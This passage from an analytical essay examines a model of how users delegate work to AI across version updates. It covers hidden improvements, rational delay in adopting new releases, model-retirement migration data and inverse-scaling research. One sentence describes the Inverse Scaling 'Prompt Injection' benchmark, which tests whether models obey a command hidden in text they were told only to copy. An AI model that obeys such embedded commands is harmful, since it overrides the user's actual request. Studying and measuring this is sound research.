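The trap depends mainly on the assumption that feedback comes only from delegated tasks. The office could run the new version on last month's accounts and compare the output with the finished books, which would take some time but put nothing at risk. Suppose a conclusive test takes time worth 2, where a perfect answer is worth 1, and there is a 1 in 10 chance that the update made accounts usable. The test then brings an expected gain of 0.08 per future accounting task, so it is worthwhile if the office expects more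 than 25 of them. The user in the model never runs such a test, because the delegation rule gives no weight to what they might learn. The result that some gains stay hidden forever therefore depends on a rather short-sighted rule. The trap is probably most serious for rare tasks, and for tasks where finding out the right answer takes a lot of time or money.

### Improvement near the edge of trusted tasks

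Proposition 15 describes how users can discover improvements without taking such risks. Suppose the user checks a trusted task x† right after the update, and the error there is now lower than their best estimate by Δ. Then, on average, the cautious estimate at another task x falls by at least

Δ · k(x, x†) / (k(x†, x†) + σ²),

where k(x, x†) is the covariance between the user's beliefs about the two tasks, k(x†, x†) is the variance of their belief about the task they checked, and σ² is the variance of the noise in a check. Good news therefore spreads further when the user sees the tasks as similar and when checks are precise.

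Suppose the office's beliefs about letters and contract summaries have a correlation of 0.6, and the noise in a check has a standard deviation of 0.2. The first letter it checks after the update has an error of 0.1, which is 0.3 lower than expected. The best estimate for contract summaries falls by 0.3 × 0.024/0.08 = 0.09, to 0.61, and the standard deviation narrows to about 0.18. The cautious estimate drops from 1.1 to 0.97, just below q. The office starts delegating contract summaries and gains 0.5 on each, although it hasn't checked any since the update.

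Contract summaries could in turn lead users to delegate other work. A region stays hidden only if tasks that the user still won't delegate separate it from the tasks they trust the model with. Gans concludes that improvements near the limit of what users already trust are disproportionately valuable because they lead users to delegate more.

### When inherited trust becomes dangerous

Monotone improvement keeps inherited trust safe, because any upper bound on the old version's error also holds for the new version. Safety requires only the weaker condition that the error on trusted tasks stay below q. If the error on letters had risen from 0.4 to 0.9, the office would have earned less from the AI but still done better than without it.

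Without such a guarantee, the same inherited beliefs can cause harm. Suppose the update raises the error on letters from 0.4 to 1.5, so each delegated letter loses 0.5. The office in the example would stop delegating letters after one check, because an error of 1.5 would raise its cautious estimate to 1.23. But an office with much more experience of the old version, and a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.2, would need 15 such checks before its cautious estimate exceeded q. If it checks one letter in twenty, it would send out about 300 bad letters before it stopped.

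Longer experience with the old version makes a user slower to notice that the new one is worse, because the user in the model treats results from the new version as more evidence about the same system. A user who knew that updates could make things worse would become less certain after each update. If the office raised its standard deviation for letters to 0.4, its cautious estimate would be 1.2, and it would have to stop delegating letters until it had checked them again.

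Rechecking every task after an update can take many tests. Gans derives an upper bound on the uncertainty that remains if a user always tests the task they are least sure about. For a moderately rough reliability map (a Matérn kernel with smoothness 1.5), halving the bound takes about 2.5 times as many tests if tasks vary along one dimension, but about 20 times as many if they vary along ten. The result guarantees that learning will be at least this fast, although Gans calls it a "speed limit". The testing strategy also requires the user to try tasks that may be unsafe. A team with one fixed workflow could probably recheck it after every update, but someone who uses the AI for everything could not recheck all their tasks each time.

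### The experiment by Bansal and colleagues

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) found in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that a more accurate AI can make a human-AI team perform worse. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a shorter workshop version, describes the experiment. Workers hired online played a game in which an AI labeled objects as defective or not. For each object, a worker could accept the AI's label, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, or use a computation that was always right but earned nothing.

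Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting every label also earned nothing on average. Workers could make money only by learning where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares. After each object, they found out whether the label had been right.

Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group the errors followed the same pattern as before, and for another they shrank to a subset of the old ones, such as small blue squares. For a third group the update introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right. The third group did worse than workers who received no update, because they had to learn the pattern of errors again. When the update introduced no new errors, performance improved.

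The two kinds of update are so unequal because a more accurate AI could raise a worker's earnings by at most 0.2 cents per object but could lower them by 3 cents. A worker who had learned the old pattern perfectly would accept 80% of the labels and earn 3.2 cents per object. If an update then removed some errors and added none, the worker would still earn 3.2 cents without learning anything new, and 3.4 cents after learning the new pattern. But in the worst case, where every remaining error fell on an object whose label the worker accepted, earnings would drop to 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents.

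The harm was temporary, since performance stabilized again once workers had relearned the pattern. But these workers had immediate and perfect feedback, which few real users have, so in many jobs the recovery would probably take much longer.

Bansal and colleagues also checked whether ordinary retraining introduces new errors. They trained two kinds of classifier on 200 examples and then on 5,000, to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The larger training set improved overall performance in all six cases. But of the answers that the first classifier had right, the second got between 24% and 60% wrong. These are small models, trained separately on very different amounts of data, so the rates shouldn't be applied to language models. (The researchers also proposed a training method that penalizes new errors.)

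### Later studies of users

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), a conceptual paper, calls it "update opacity" when users cannot see how an update has changed a model's reasoning. It argues that the problem is worst for users who know the old version well and are confident in it, which fits the calculation above for the experienced office.

People also find it hard to judge whether an update has helped. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) analyzed data from 280 people who corrected the moves of an AI agent in a simple grid game. After each round of corrections, most participants watched the old and updated agents play side by side and chose which to keep. The researchers had told them that updates could make the agent worse.

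When an update made the agent worse across a set of 18 boards, participants who saw the two agents on the board they had just corrected chose correctly only 42.0% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Participants who saw a board chosen to bring out the difference between the agents chose correctly 72.7% of the time.

Solomon and colleagues attribute the mistakes to a tendency to assume that feedback always helps. This may partly explain them, but updates were also more likely to help on the corrected board than on average across all boards (74% versus 65% in the group that received every update automatically). Some participants may have correctly seen an improvement on one board and wrongly assumed it held everywhere.

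These participants were too trusting, unlike the users in Gans's model, who are too cautious. The two findings are compatible, because people may accept an update too readily and still fail to try it on new kinds of work. But the findings suggest that real users are less protected against bad updates than the cautious rule implies.

People also generalize further than Proposition 14 allows. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI that was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Participants who rated the AI's accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next, even though the tasks were unrelated. A real office that had good experiences using an AI for letters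 could therefore try it on accounts, which would weaken the trap. The office could also come to trust the AI in a region that had just got worse.

Biswas and colleagues also found that people changed their beliefs only about half as much as Bayes' rule requires. At that rate, the cautious estimate for contract summaries in the earlier example would be about 1.02 after the good letter, and the office would still not delegate them. People who change their beliefs this slowly would also trust a model for too long after an update made it worse. But the simulated AI never changed during the experiment, so people may behave differently when they know they have a new version.

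A direct test of the trap would silently improve a region that users avoid and measure how long they take to return to it. None of these experiments did that, but two studies of chat logs give mixed, indirect evidence. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) followed 7,955 users of a free chatbot service. Users settled into habitual ways of phrasing requests within a handful of sessions, but began exploring again after switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. These users had chosen to open a separate GPT-4 page, so they knew that the model was different, whereas a silent update would give them no such prompt to explore. The study also measured how people worded their requests, not which tasks they were willing to delegate.

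Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, looked more directly at what people use AI for by following about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Individual habits changed very little, shifting slightly from exploration towards familiar uses. Users as a group did take on more complex tasks, but mainly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that people may not discover more useful tasks without outside prompting. They also found that the data source behind the GPT-4 result overrepresents highly active users, so the return to exploration may be less common among ordinary users.

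## Why slow adoption can be rational even with perfect information

Gans remarks that, without monotone improvement, risk could justify slow adoption even under perfect information, but he gives no model to support this. A small example shows that he can be right, but only if the user cannot keep the old version alongside the new one.

### A user who should refuse the upgrade

Suppose a user with an error tolerance of q = 1 has work in two regions.

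| Region | Share of work | Old error | New error | Old payoff | New payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| B | 40% | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.7 |

The average expected error falls from 0.72 to 0.54, so a benchmark with this mix of tasks would show a 25% improvement. But a fully informed user does slightly worse with the new version. With the old version, they use it only for region A, which is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 per task. With the new version, they use it for everything, which is worth 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46 per task.

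The average is misleading because most of the improvement is in region B, where this user didn't use the AI. Cutting the error there from 1.5 to 1.0 only brings the region to break-even, so that improvement is worth nothing to them. A user who couldn't tell the regions apart, and gave the old version all their work, would go from 0.28 to 0.46. Perfect information makes the upgrade less attractive here because the informed user was already avoiding the old version's worst failures.

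Small changes reverse this result. A user with less than about 58% of their work in region A should upgrade. A user with the original mix should also upgrade if their error tolerance is above 1.05, so the people who hold back are those with higher stakes.

Gans's remark is slightly imprecise about both speed and risk. This user never adopts the release, and is a slow adopter only if a later one brings region A back to 0.2 while keeping region B at 0.3. Then they skip one version and adopt the next. They refuse the release because the old version gives them a higher payoff. This isn't risk aversion, since their payoff falls in proportion to the expected error.

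### Keeping both versions

If the user can run both versions, they should send tasks in region A to the old one and tasks in region B to the new one. That is worth 0.48 + 0.28 = 0.76 per task, far more than either version alone, so the user no longer has a reason to wait.

The same argument works for any pair of versions. A fully informed user can send each task to whichever version has the lower expected error, or do it without AI if neither is good enough. This is worth at least as much as using one version for everything. So if adding a second version costs nothing, a new release never hurts such a user, no matter how many regions it makes worse.

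Gans's remark therefore needs a further condition. His setup contains one that he doesn't discuss, which is that the user cannot go back to the old version once the new one replaces it.

### When the old version goes away

Many users have to choose a single version. A chat service may change its default model for everyone, and a company may approve only one version for work with client data. The user then has to compare 0.48 with 0.46, and delaying the switch is rational as long as they control its date.

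Users of commercial models can rarely put off switching for long, because every request to an old model fails after its shutdown date. Kim (2026) reports in *When the Model Retires* that Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it shuts down a publicly released model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models but may give as little as two weeks for previews. According to trackers cited in the study, a model typically lasts 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24.

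A fixed shutdown date weakens the case for waiting. If a perfect answer is worth 1 and the old version is better by 0.02 per task, an office with 100 tasks a month would gain only 0.02 × 600 = 12 by keeping it for its last six months. The office would still have to switch at the end. Waiting saves it a switch only if another release comes out before then and it can move straight to that one.

### Switching costs

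A switching cost can justify delay even if no release makes anything worse. Suppose a new release comes out every six months and raises the office's payoff by 0.05 per task. Switching to a new release costs 40, however large the improvement.

If the office expects to take the next release anyway, the current one is worth only 0.05 × 600 = 30 to it before then, less than the cost of moving. Once the next release is out, the office is two steps behind and would lose 60 by waiting another six months, so it should move. The best policy is to take every second release, which costs an average of 35 per half-year in fees and missed improvements, compared with 40 for taking every release and about 43 for taking every third.

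This office knows exactly what it is missing, and Assumption 6 holds throughout. Gans can attribute missed gains to ignorance alone because switching is free in his model. He later mentions that users may carry old beliefs across updates when "re-verification and workflow adjustment are costly", but he treats the result as a problem of discovery. A user with perfect information has nothing to discover but may still have to rewrite code, retrain staff or produce test results for a client or regulator.

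Losing skill can also be a reason not to switch technologies. In *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology*, Jovanovic and Nyarko (1996) modeled someone who becomes more productive the longer they use a technology. Switching to a better one temporarily reduces their expertise, and the bigger the leap, the more expertise they lose. Someone can be so skilled with an old technology that it is rational never to switch, while a less skilled person keeps switching and eventually overtakes them.

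For example, an expert might earn 0.8 per task with the old version of an AI. With the new one, they would earn 0.5 on each of the first 300 tasks, while they learn how it behaves, and 0.9 after that. They would earn 90 less during those 300 tasks than with the old version, and would need another 900 tasks to make up the difference. A newcomer who would start at 0.5 with either version has no reason to choose the old one. If releases arrive more often than every 1,200 tasks, an expert who has to relearn each one would not break even before the next release.

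Whether Assumption 6 allows this kind of delay depends on what counts as a task. If the wording of the prompt is part of the task, as it is for Gans, the expert could keep using their old prompts and lose nothing. If tasks are defined only by subject or skill, a model could improve at all of them and its most experienced users could still need months to adjust.

### Waiting for a better version

The office with perfect information knows both existing versions, but it doesn't know what the next one will be like. Economists have long argued that this kind of uncertainty can explain delays that look irrational. In *On technological expectations* (1976, reprinted in *Inside the Black Box*, 1983), Nathan Rosenberg argued that a firm that passes up a profitable machine may be behaving sensibly if it expects a better one soon, though it seems to be making a mistake if an observer assumes that technology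 will stand still. Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, tested the argument on firms' decisions and found support for it.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book on investment shows how to value waiting. When an investment is costly to reverse and its future value is uncertain, investing now gives up the option to decide later with more information. A project that would more than pay for itself today can therefore be worth postponing.

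Suppose moving to the current release costs 100 and brings gains worth 120, of which 15 arrive in the first six months. There is an even chance that a much better release, worth 200, will come out in six months. Ignoring interest, the choices compare as follows:

| Choice | If the better release appears | If it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch now | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Wait six months | 100 | 5 | 52.5 |

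An office that switches now would not switch again, because the better release would add only 95 to its gains and cost another 100. Waiting is the better choice if the better release has more than about a 16% chance of arriving. In this example, too, no release is worse than its predecessor at anything.

*The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) surveys several models of this kind. Farzin and colleagues assumed in 1998 that technologies only become more valuable and that a firm can adopt just once. They found that the firm should still wait longer than a simple comparison of costs and benefits would suggest. Doraszelski later showed that the same holds for a firm that can switch any fixed number of times. In a 1984 model by Balcer and Lippman, a firm that knows exactly what the current technology is worth can still postpone buying it after the announcement of a new discovery.

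These models assume that the technology's overall value never falls, which is a weaker assumption than monotone improvement on every task. But their reasoning doesn't depend on losses in any region, so it would still hold under the stronger assumption. It also implies that faster AI progress can slow the adoption of each release, since users have more to gain by waiting for the next.

Delays outside computing have lasted much longer than six months. Hoppe gives the example of the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking developed in 1949. No major American producer adopted it until 1964, and it accounted for only 12.2% of US steel capacity in 1968 but 80% by 1980. Doraszelski suggests that firms may have been waiting for the furnace to improve, though misjudging it could also have caused a long delay.

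### Losses that grow faster than error

So far each extra unit of error has cost the same amount. In high-stakes work one large mistake can cost more than many small ones, for instance by leading to a lawsuit. Gans allows for this later in his paper by changing the payoff to

U(x) = 1 − V(x)/q − φ(V(x)/q)²,

where φ measures how heavily large errors count. He then compares two competing products, one with a lower average error and the other with fewer extreme errors. The same algebra applies to a new version and an old one. Let m be the average expected error over all tasks, and v the average of its square. If the new version has a lower m but a higher v, Proposition 16 says that users prefer the old version when their error tolerance is below

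q* = φ(v_new − v_old)/(m_old − m_new).

For example, suppose the old version has an expected error of 0.5 on every task, while the new one has 0.1 on 90% of tasks and 3 on the other 10%. The new version's average error is lower (0.39 against 0.5), but its average squared error is higher (0.909 against 0.25). With φ = 1, the cutoff for q is about 6. A user with q = 10 should upgrade, because they get 0.952 from the new version and 0.948 from the old one. A user with q = 2 should not, because they get 0.58 from the new version and 0.69 from the old one.

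This risk argument assumes imperfect information, so it doesn't provide the support that Gans's earlier remark needed, even though it appears to. The users in Proposition 16 know how errors are distributed overall but cannot see which tasks have the large ones. If the user with q = 2 could see them, they would use the new version for the reliable 90% of tasks and get 0.85, so they should upgrade after all.

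Steeper losses can still give an informed user more reason to refuse the new version. In the two-region example, setting φ = 1 makes the new version's error of 0.7 in region A too large to accept. The old version is then worth 0.46 per task and the new one 0.24, a much wider gap than before. But a user who could keep both would get 0.70, so steep losses justify delay only when the user has to choose a single version.

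Proposition 16 also requires a rather special pair of versions. Suppose the old version's known points are evenly spaced and the new version's fall at random. Gans's formulas then give the new version a lower average error only if it has more than twice as many points. Once it has about 2.45 times as many, its average squared error is lower too, and users prefer it whatever their stakes. Average and extreme errors therefore conflict only when the new version has between 2 and about 2.45 times as many points. Under monotone improvement this conflict can't arise, because if expected error doesn't rise anywhere, its average square can't rise either.

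### Telling prudence from ignorance

An office that stays with an old version of a model may not have discovered what the new one can do, or it may know that the new one is worse at the office's main work. Its usage log would look the same in either case, with the same tasks going to the old model. So we can't tell from the adoption rate alone whether users are missing out on gains or avoiding losses.

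The difference matters because the remedies are not the same:

| Reason for staying | What would help | Immediate effect of a forced upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| The user doesn't know what has improved | Test results on the user's own tasks | The user gains |
| The new version is worse at work the user relies on | Repairing that region, or keeping the old version for it | The user loses |
| Switching costs too much | Easier migration | The user pays more than the release is worth to them |
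| A better version may come soon | A cheaper second switch | The user may have to pay twice |

More information can slow adoption. In the two-region example, a user who saw only the average error would upgrade, but one who saw the error in each region would not. If a developer responded to slow adoption by publishing detailed results, some customers might reasonably become more reluctant to upgrade.

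Staying uninformed can also be rational. Hoppe describes a 1985 model by McCardle in which a firm must pay for each piece of information about a new technology. After some discouraging results, the firm may rationally stop testing because more information would cost too much, and so reject a technology that would have been profitable.

To separate these explanations, a researcher would need both versions' errors on each user's own tasks, the cost of switching, and a record of which tasks go to which version. These data would show whether staying with the old version was the better choice. An experiment would be more convincing. A provider could give a random half of its customers the test results for their own work. If ignorance were the problem, those customers should start using the new version in the regions where it is better. Separately, the provider could offer a random half free migration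 and continued access to the old version. Prudent customers should respond by moving only their tasks in the improved regions, while customers who didn't know about the improvements would have little reason to respond.

### Evidence from developers

Kim's study is the most detailed evidence on late upgrades. It matches changes to public code on GitHub between 2024 and 2026 to the dates on which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google shut down particular models. Among 3,933 changes connected with the retired models, an estimated 82% of the genuine migrations came after the shutdown date. Two people checked a sample of 300, and Kim corrected the estimate for false matches. The median migration came 39 days after the shutdown.

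Caution about losses can explain why a developer would use an old model until its last day, but not why they would leave an application calling a model that no longer exists. The effort of changing the code doesn't explain the delay well either. Applications that only sent prompts to a model needed a median of 6 added lines, while those built on fine-tuned models needed 693. Yet 73% of the changes to the prompt-only applications came after the shutdown, compared with 65% for the fine-tuned ones.

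Inattention seems a more likely explanation in many cases. Several developers learned of the retirement only when their requests began to fail. Projects that went through two or more retirements were no more likely to migrate in time on later occasions, although there were only 85 such projects. But some of the delay may have been harmless. Of the genuine late migrations, 40% repaired something that had broken, while 45% were planned changes whose descriptions mentioned no failure. Some of those applications were probably not in active use, so their developers would have lost little by waiting.

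Developers tend to migrate earlier when they get longer notice. When Anthropic retired models on 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% of migrations were late, compared with 13% when OpenAI retired its Assistants API on a year's notice. Kim's regression implies that doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late migration by about 60%. But the comparison depends heavily on the Assistants API, and developers may have planned ahead because leaving it meant rewriting code. With about six months' notice, 59% to 97% of migrations were late, depending on the model.

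The data exclude developers who had moved to a newer model long before the retirement announcement and those who abandoned their applications, so the 82% isn't the share of all users who upgrade late. The study also has no record of how well either model did the work. Only 4.5% of the matched changes mentioned an evaluation or a set of regression tests, which suggests that few of these developers delayed upgrading because they had measured a loss. Companies with private code may be more careful.

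Monitoring data shows companies running old and new model versions side by side. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* covers more than a thousand of the monitoring firm's customers. In March 2026, 22% of them were still using GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released almost two years earlier, and 19% were using Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their successors, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, had similar shares. Companies tried new models quickly, with Sonnet 4.6 reaching 17% in its first month, but they were slow to drop old ones.

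Datadog calls this technical debt, meaning old choices that make software harder to maintain. But more than 70% of the companies used three or more models, which we would also expect if they were sending each kind of work to the model that does it best. The figures don't show which tasks went to which model, so they fit careful selection and neglect equally well.

When nobody can withdraw the old version, developers tend to keep it. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) studied 323 open-source projects that use downloadable models. The projects changed their set of models in only 406 of 2,814 steps between consecutive releases, about a third as often as they changed their ordinary software libraries. Developers mostly added models without removing the earlier ones. Some said they had added a second model to test the first, because they weren't sure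 how well it worked. In those cases, uncertainty led them to use more models rather than delay trying them.

One episode looks more like users rejecting a new version after trying it. According to Augment Code's *Developers are choosing older AI models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled 66% of requests to the company's coding tools on September 30, 2025, and 52% six days later, while the older Sonnet 4.0 rose from 23% to 37%. Ignorance is a poor explanation if users switched back after trying the new model, but these are shares of all requests and don't track individual developers. A week is also too short to tell whether the new model was worse at their work or just unfamiliar. If it was just unfamiliar, many of them may have returned to it later.

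## Whether greater size alone makes any region worse

Released models differ in more than size, so comparing them can't show whether scaling alone makes any region worse. A clean test would require training models of several sizes on the same data in the same way, with several copies of each size, since copies that differ only in their random starting point will disagree on many questions.

### A test with fifty copies of each size

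In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) came close to that design. They used five sizes of BERT, an early language model that researchers adapt to one task at a time. For each size, they ran the first stage of training ten times with different random seeds, then adapted each of the ten models to each task five times, which gave them 50 models per size and task. The tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another, whether a film review is positive, and whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing.

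Testing one model of each size would have been misleading. In one such comparison on the sentence task, LARGE, the largest model, did worse than BASE, the next size down, on 4.5% of items and better on 7%. But two copies of BASE that differed only in the seed for the last stage of training disagreed on about 8% of items, though their overall accuracy differed by only 0.1 points.

Zhong and colleagues therefore measured how often models of each size got each item right, and looked for items where that rate fell as size increased. To estimate how many of these falls were due to chance, they divided the models into two groups, each with five of the small pretrained models and five of the large ones. Size can't explain differences between these groups, so the differences show how many falls to expect by chance. Subtracting the share of falls expected by chance from the share found between small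 and large models gives a minimum for the share of items that truly got worse.

LARGE was less accurate than MINI, the smallest model, by at least 40 percentage points on 4.2% of the sentence items, compared with 0.35% in the mixed groups. So LARGE was truly worse on at least 3.9% of items, although its overall accuracy was 10 points higher. Across the three tasks, the minimum share of items on which LARGE was worse was between 1% and 4%.

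Wrong labels explain some of these losses. Zhong and colleagues checked items that MINI almost always got right and LARGE almost always got wrong, mixed with ordinary items, without knowing which were which. On the sentence task, they judged 66% of the labels in the first group clearly correct, compared with 86% for ordinary items. The gap was wider on the other two tasks, but most of the first group's labels were still correct. They found no pattern in the group's correctly labeled items.

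The lack of a pattern matters for Gans's assumption. Averaging over many copies removes the luck of a particular training run, but small models can also be right for a bad reason that every copy shares. As in Gans's model, a better-informed model can get those answers wrong even though its expected error is lower. The study therefore shows that larger models get some answers wrong that smaller ones get right, but not that they are worse across a whole region. BERT is also very small by current standards, with about 340 million parameters in its large version.

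### Tasks on which larger models did worse

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, used a contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize to look for whole regions where larger language models do worse. They invited the public to submit tasks showing this pattern, with at least 300 examples each. They ran the entries on series of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, each containing several sizes trained in broadly similar ways, and included private models that entrants couldn't test. They gave prizes to 11 of the 99 submissions but withheld the larger prizes, partly because no entry made a strong enough case that the failure would matter in practice. Since the entrants were looking for failures, the results show that such regions exist but not how common they are.

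They propose four causes:

- Memorized text overrides the instructions. In Memo Trap, a model has to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy", and larger models are more likely to choose "fonder".
- The model imitates mistakes that people make. In Modus Tollens, it has to accept a valid argument that many people wrongly reject.
- An easier task distracts from the real one. When a question asks what a beagle is *not*, larger models recognize that a beagle is a dog, miss the "not" and answer "dog".
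- Examples in the prompt mislead. In Hindsight Neglect, every good bet among the examples also wins, so larger models judge the next bet by its outcome and ignore the odds.

The Modus Tollens task is weaker evidence than the negated questions. Small models scored close to 100% on it and larger ones close to zero, but the right answer was always "yes", so a small model that agreed with everything would get full marks. On the negated questions, small models performed at chance, getting about half right, while many larger ones did worse than chance.

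More training, like more parameters, can make a model worse in some regions. McKenzie and colleagues tested 15 snapshots of Anthropic's models from different points in training. At every model size, performance on Hindsight Neglect and the negated questions got worse as training went on. This happened even though the training data was nested, as Gans's proof requires. Each later snapshot had been trained on all the text used for the earlier ones, plus more.

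In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the 11 tasks on PaLM, a Google model with up to 540 billion parameters. Its largest version took about five times as much computing power to train as any model in the original contest. As size increased, performance still fell on four tasks, fell and then recovered on six, which they call U-shaped scaling, and rose throughout on one. They suggest that medium-sized models are just capable enough to do the distracting task instead of the intended one, while large models can ignore it.

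Under U-shaped scaling, performance falls before it recovers, so a larger model can still be worse than a smaller one. A user who moved from the small model to the medium one got worse results until a large one became available, and on several tasks the largest PaLM was no better than the smallest. Performance can also improve with scale and then decline, as it did on Prompt Injection, which tests whether a model obeys a command hidden in text that it was only supposed to copy or capitalize. Models got better at ignoring the command up to about 10²¹ training operations and then got worse in every series.

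The results also depend on the prompt. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example, performance became U-shaped or flat on the four tasks where PaLM had kept getting worse. When the example also included step-by-step reasoning, performance on four tasks improved steadily with size. Gans treats the wording of the prompt as part of the task, so his inequality could hold for a user who supplies an example but fail for one who asks the question without one.

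### Separating size from instruction training

Most people use models that developers have also trained to follow instructions. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography, and classed each response as correct, wrong or avoiding the question. The larger, more instructable models were right more often, but they also avoided fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. They still made mistakes on problems that people find easy.

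Whether such a model is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, an old model gets 40 right, gets 20 wrong and avoids 40, while its successor gets 60 right, gets 35 wrong and avoids 5. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an avoided question 0, the successor is better, by 25 to 20. If a wrong answer scores −2 instead, the successor is worse, with −10 against 0.

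Instruction training is probably the main cause of this shift, since wrong answers rose most between raw models and the versions trained to follow instructions. Earlier models also made mistakes on easy problems, so those mistakes aren't evidence of a decline either. Zhou and colleagues show that scaling up did not create a region where users can safely stop checking answers, but that doesn't mean greater size made a region worse.

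The contest results separate the effect of size from that of instruction training more clearly. In one task, Resisting Correction, a model has to repeat a sentence without fixing its typo. Larger models did worse even without instruction training, so size was enough to cause the loss. The decline was steeper in two model series that developers had trained to follow instructions, which is surprising because the task instructed them to repeat the sentence exactly.

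### Trends on ordinary benchmarks

Entrants chose the contest tasks because models failed on them, so those tasks may be unusual. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 established tasks from an earlier study of scaling. As the models got better at predicting text, their performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the tasks (39%).

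Performance fell, or rose and then fell, on only some of the other 61% of tasks. On others it was noisy or showed no trend, and on the rest it jumped suddenly, which monotone improvement allows and the quantization model would lead us to expect. Details of the test also matter. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, performance rose and then fell in one research group's experiments but improved cleanly in another's, even though both groups trained models on the same collection of text. One difference was that the first group offered fewer answer choices.

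Changes in data may matter more than changes in size. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) calls the evidence on individual tasks mixed, but highlights a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that, as long as the training data stays the same, how well a model predicts text corresponds to what it can do, whatever its size or architecture. That would make scaling on fixed data more predictable than most releases. Scaling could still make a model worse at some tasks, though, because better text prediction could correspond to worse performance on them.

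An average can also hide losses. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) tested 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. Among the smaller models, scores on easy questions rose and then fell as size increased, while scores on hard questions fell and then rose. These trends roughly canceled out, so the average hardly changed. Beyond a certain size, scores on both improved.

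Some of the decline on easy questions may just reflect lucky guesses by the smaller models. Wu and Lo counted a question as easy if those models did well on it, whatever the reason. One of their easiest questions asks what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. The smaller models favored the first option, which was correct, and gave each later option a lower probability than the one before. This pattern could come from a bias toward the first option rather than knowledge of history.

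The most extensive recent evidence comes from models that read both images and text. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested 19 openly available models from four families on 29,386 questions. Within each family, they compared every pair of model sizes on each category with at least 20 questions. The smaller model correctly answered at least five more questions than the larger one in 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%). Its lead was statistically significant in 133 of these (1.3% of all comparisons), before correction for the number of tests. Chance alone could produce significant results in up to 5% of comparisons between equally good models, so these 133 results are weak evidence that greater size caused losses.

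But some individual losses are too large to be luck. On Jigsaw, which tests whether a model can fit pieces of an image together, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL got 84% right and the 32-billion version only 62%. In the separately developed Molmo 2 family, the score fell from 79% with 4 billion parameters to 59% with 8 billion. Thirteen categories had reversals in at least three of the four families, which suggests the cause is not always a quirk of one developer's training.

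But these comparisons do not isolate size. Models in the same family may differ in their image-processing component, training data or later training, and the study has only one copy of each size. In categories with a reversal within a family, performance usually went up and down as size increased instead of falling steadily. Quirks of individual models would explain that pattern at least as well as size would. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to train several copies of each size, as Zhong and colleagues did, which would be very expensive for models this large.

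Larger models may sometimes lose points because of how they answer rather than what they know. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) found that models with up to 10 billion parameters beat those with at least 70 billion on 7.7% of 1,485 ordinary test problems. On those problems, asking for brief answers cut the larger models' deficit from 44 points to 15, and put them ahead in mathematics and science. Hakim concludes that larger models make mistakes because they write too much. This is plausible, but the study mixes models from different families. Hakim also chose the problems because larger models did worse on them under the original prompt, so almost any new prompt would probably have narrowed the gap.

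### Longer reasoning at answer time

Developers can also scale up the computing power a model uses per question by letting it reason for longer. Comparing short and long reasoning in the same model avoids the differences in training that complicate comparisons between models of different sizes.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues designed tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant mathematics and asks how many fruits there are. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got almost every question right without extended reasoning, but only 85% to 90% with long reasoning. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was much more stable. Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and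 stress. Showing the model a few students with their actual grades largely fixed the problem.

The evidence on logic puzzles is less clear. When the models' reasoning length wasn't set in advance, their longer attempts at a puzzle were less accurate than their shorter ones. But the longer reasoning may have resulted from difficulty with the puzzle rather than caused the errors. When Gema and colleagues prompted for more reasoning, several models did better. They also found that longer reasoning didn't reduce accuracy on standard arithmetic tests, so these results don't show that it is harmful in general.

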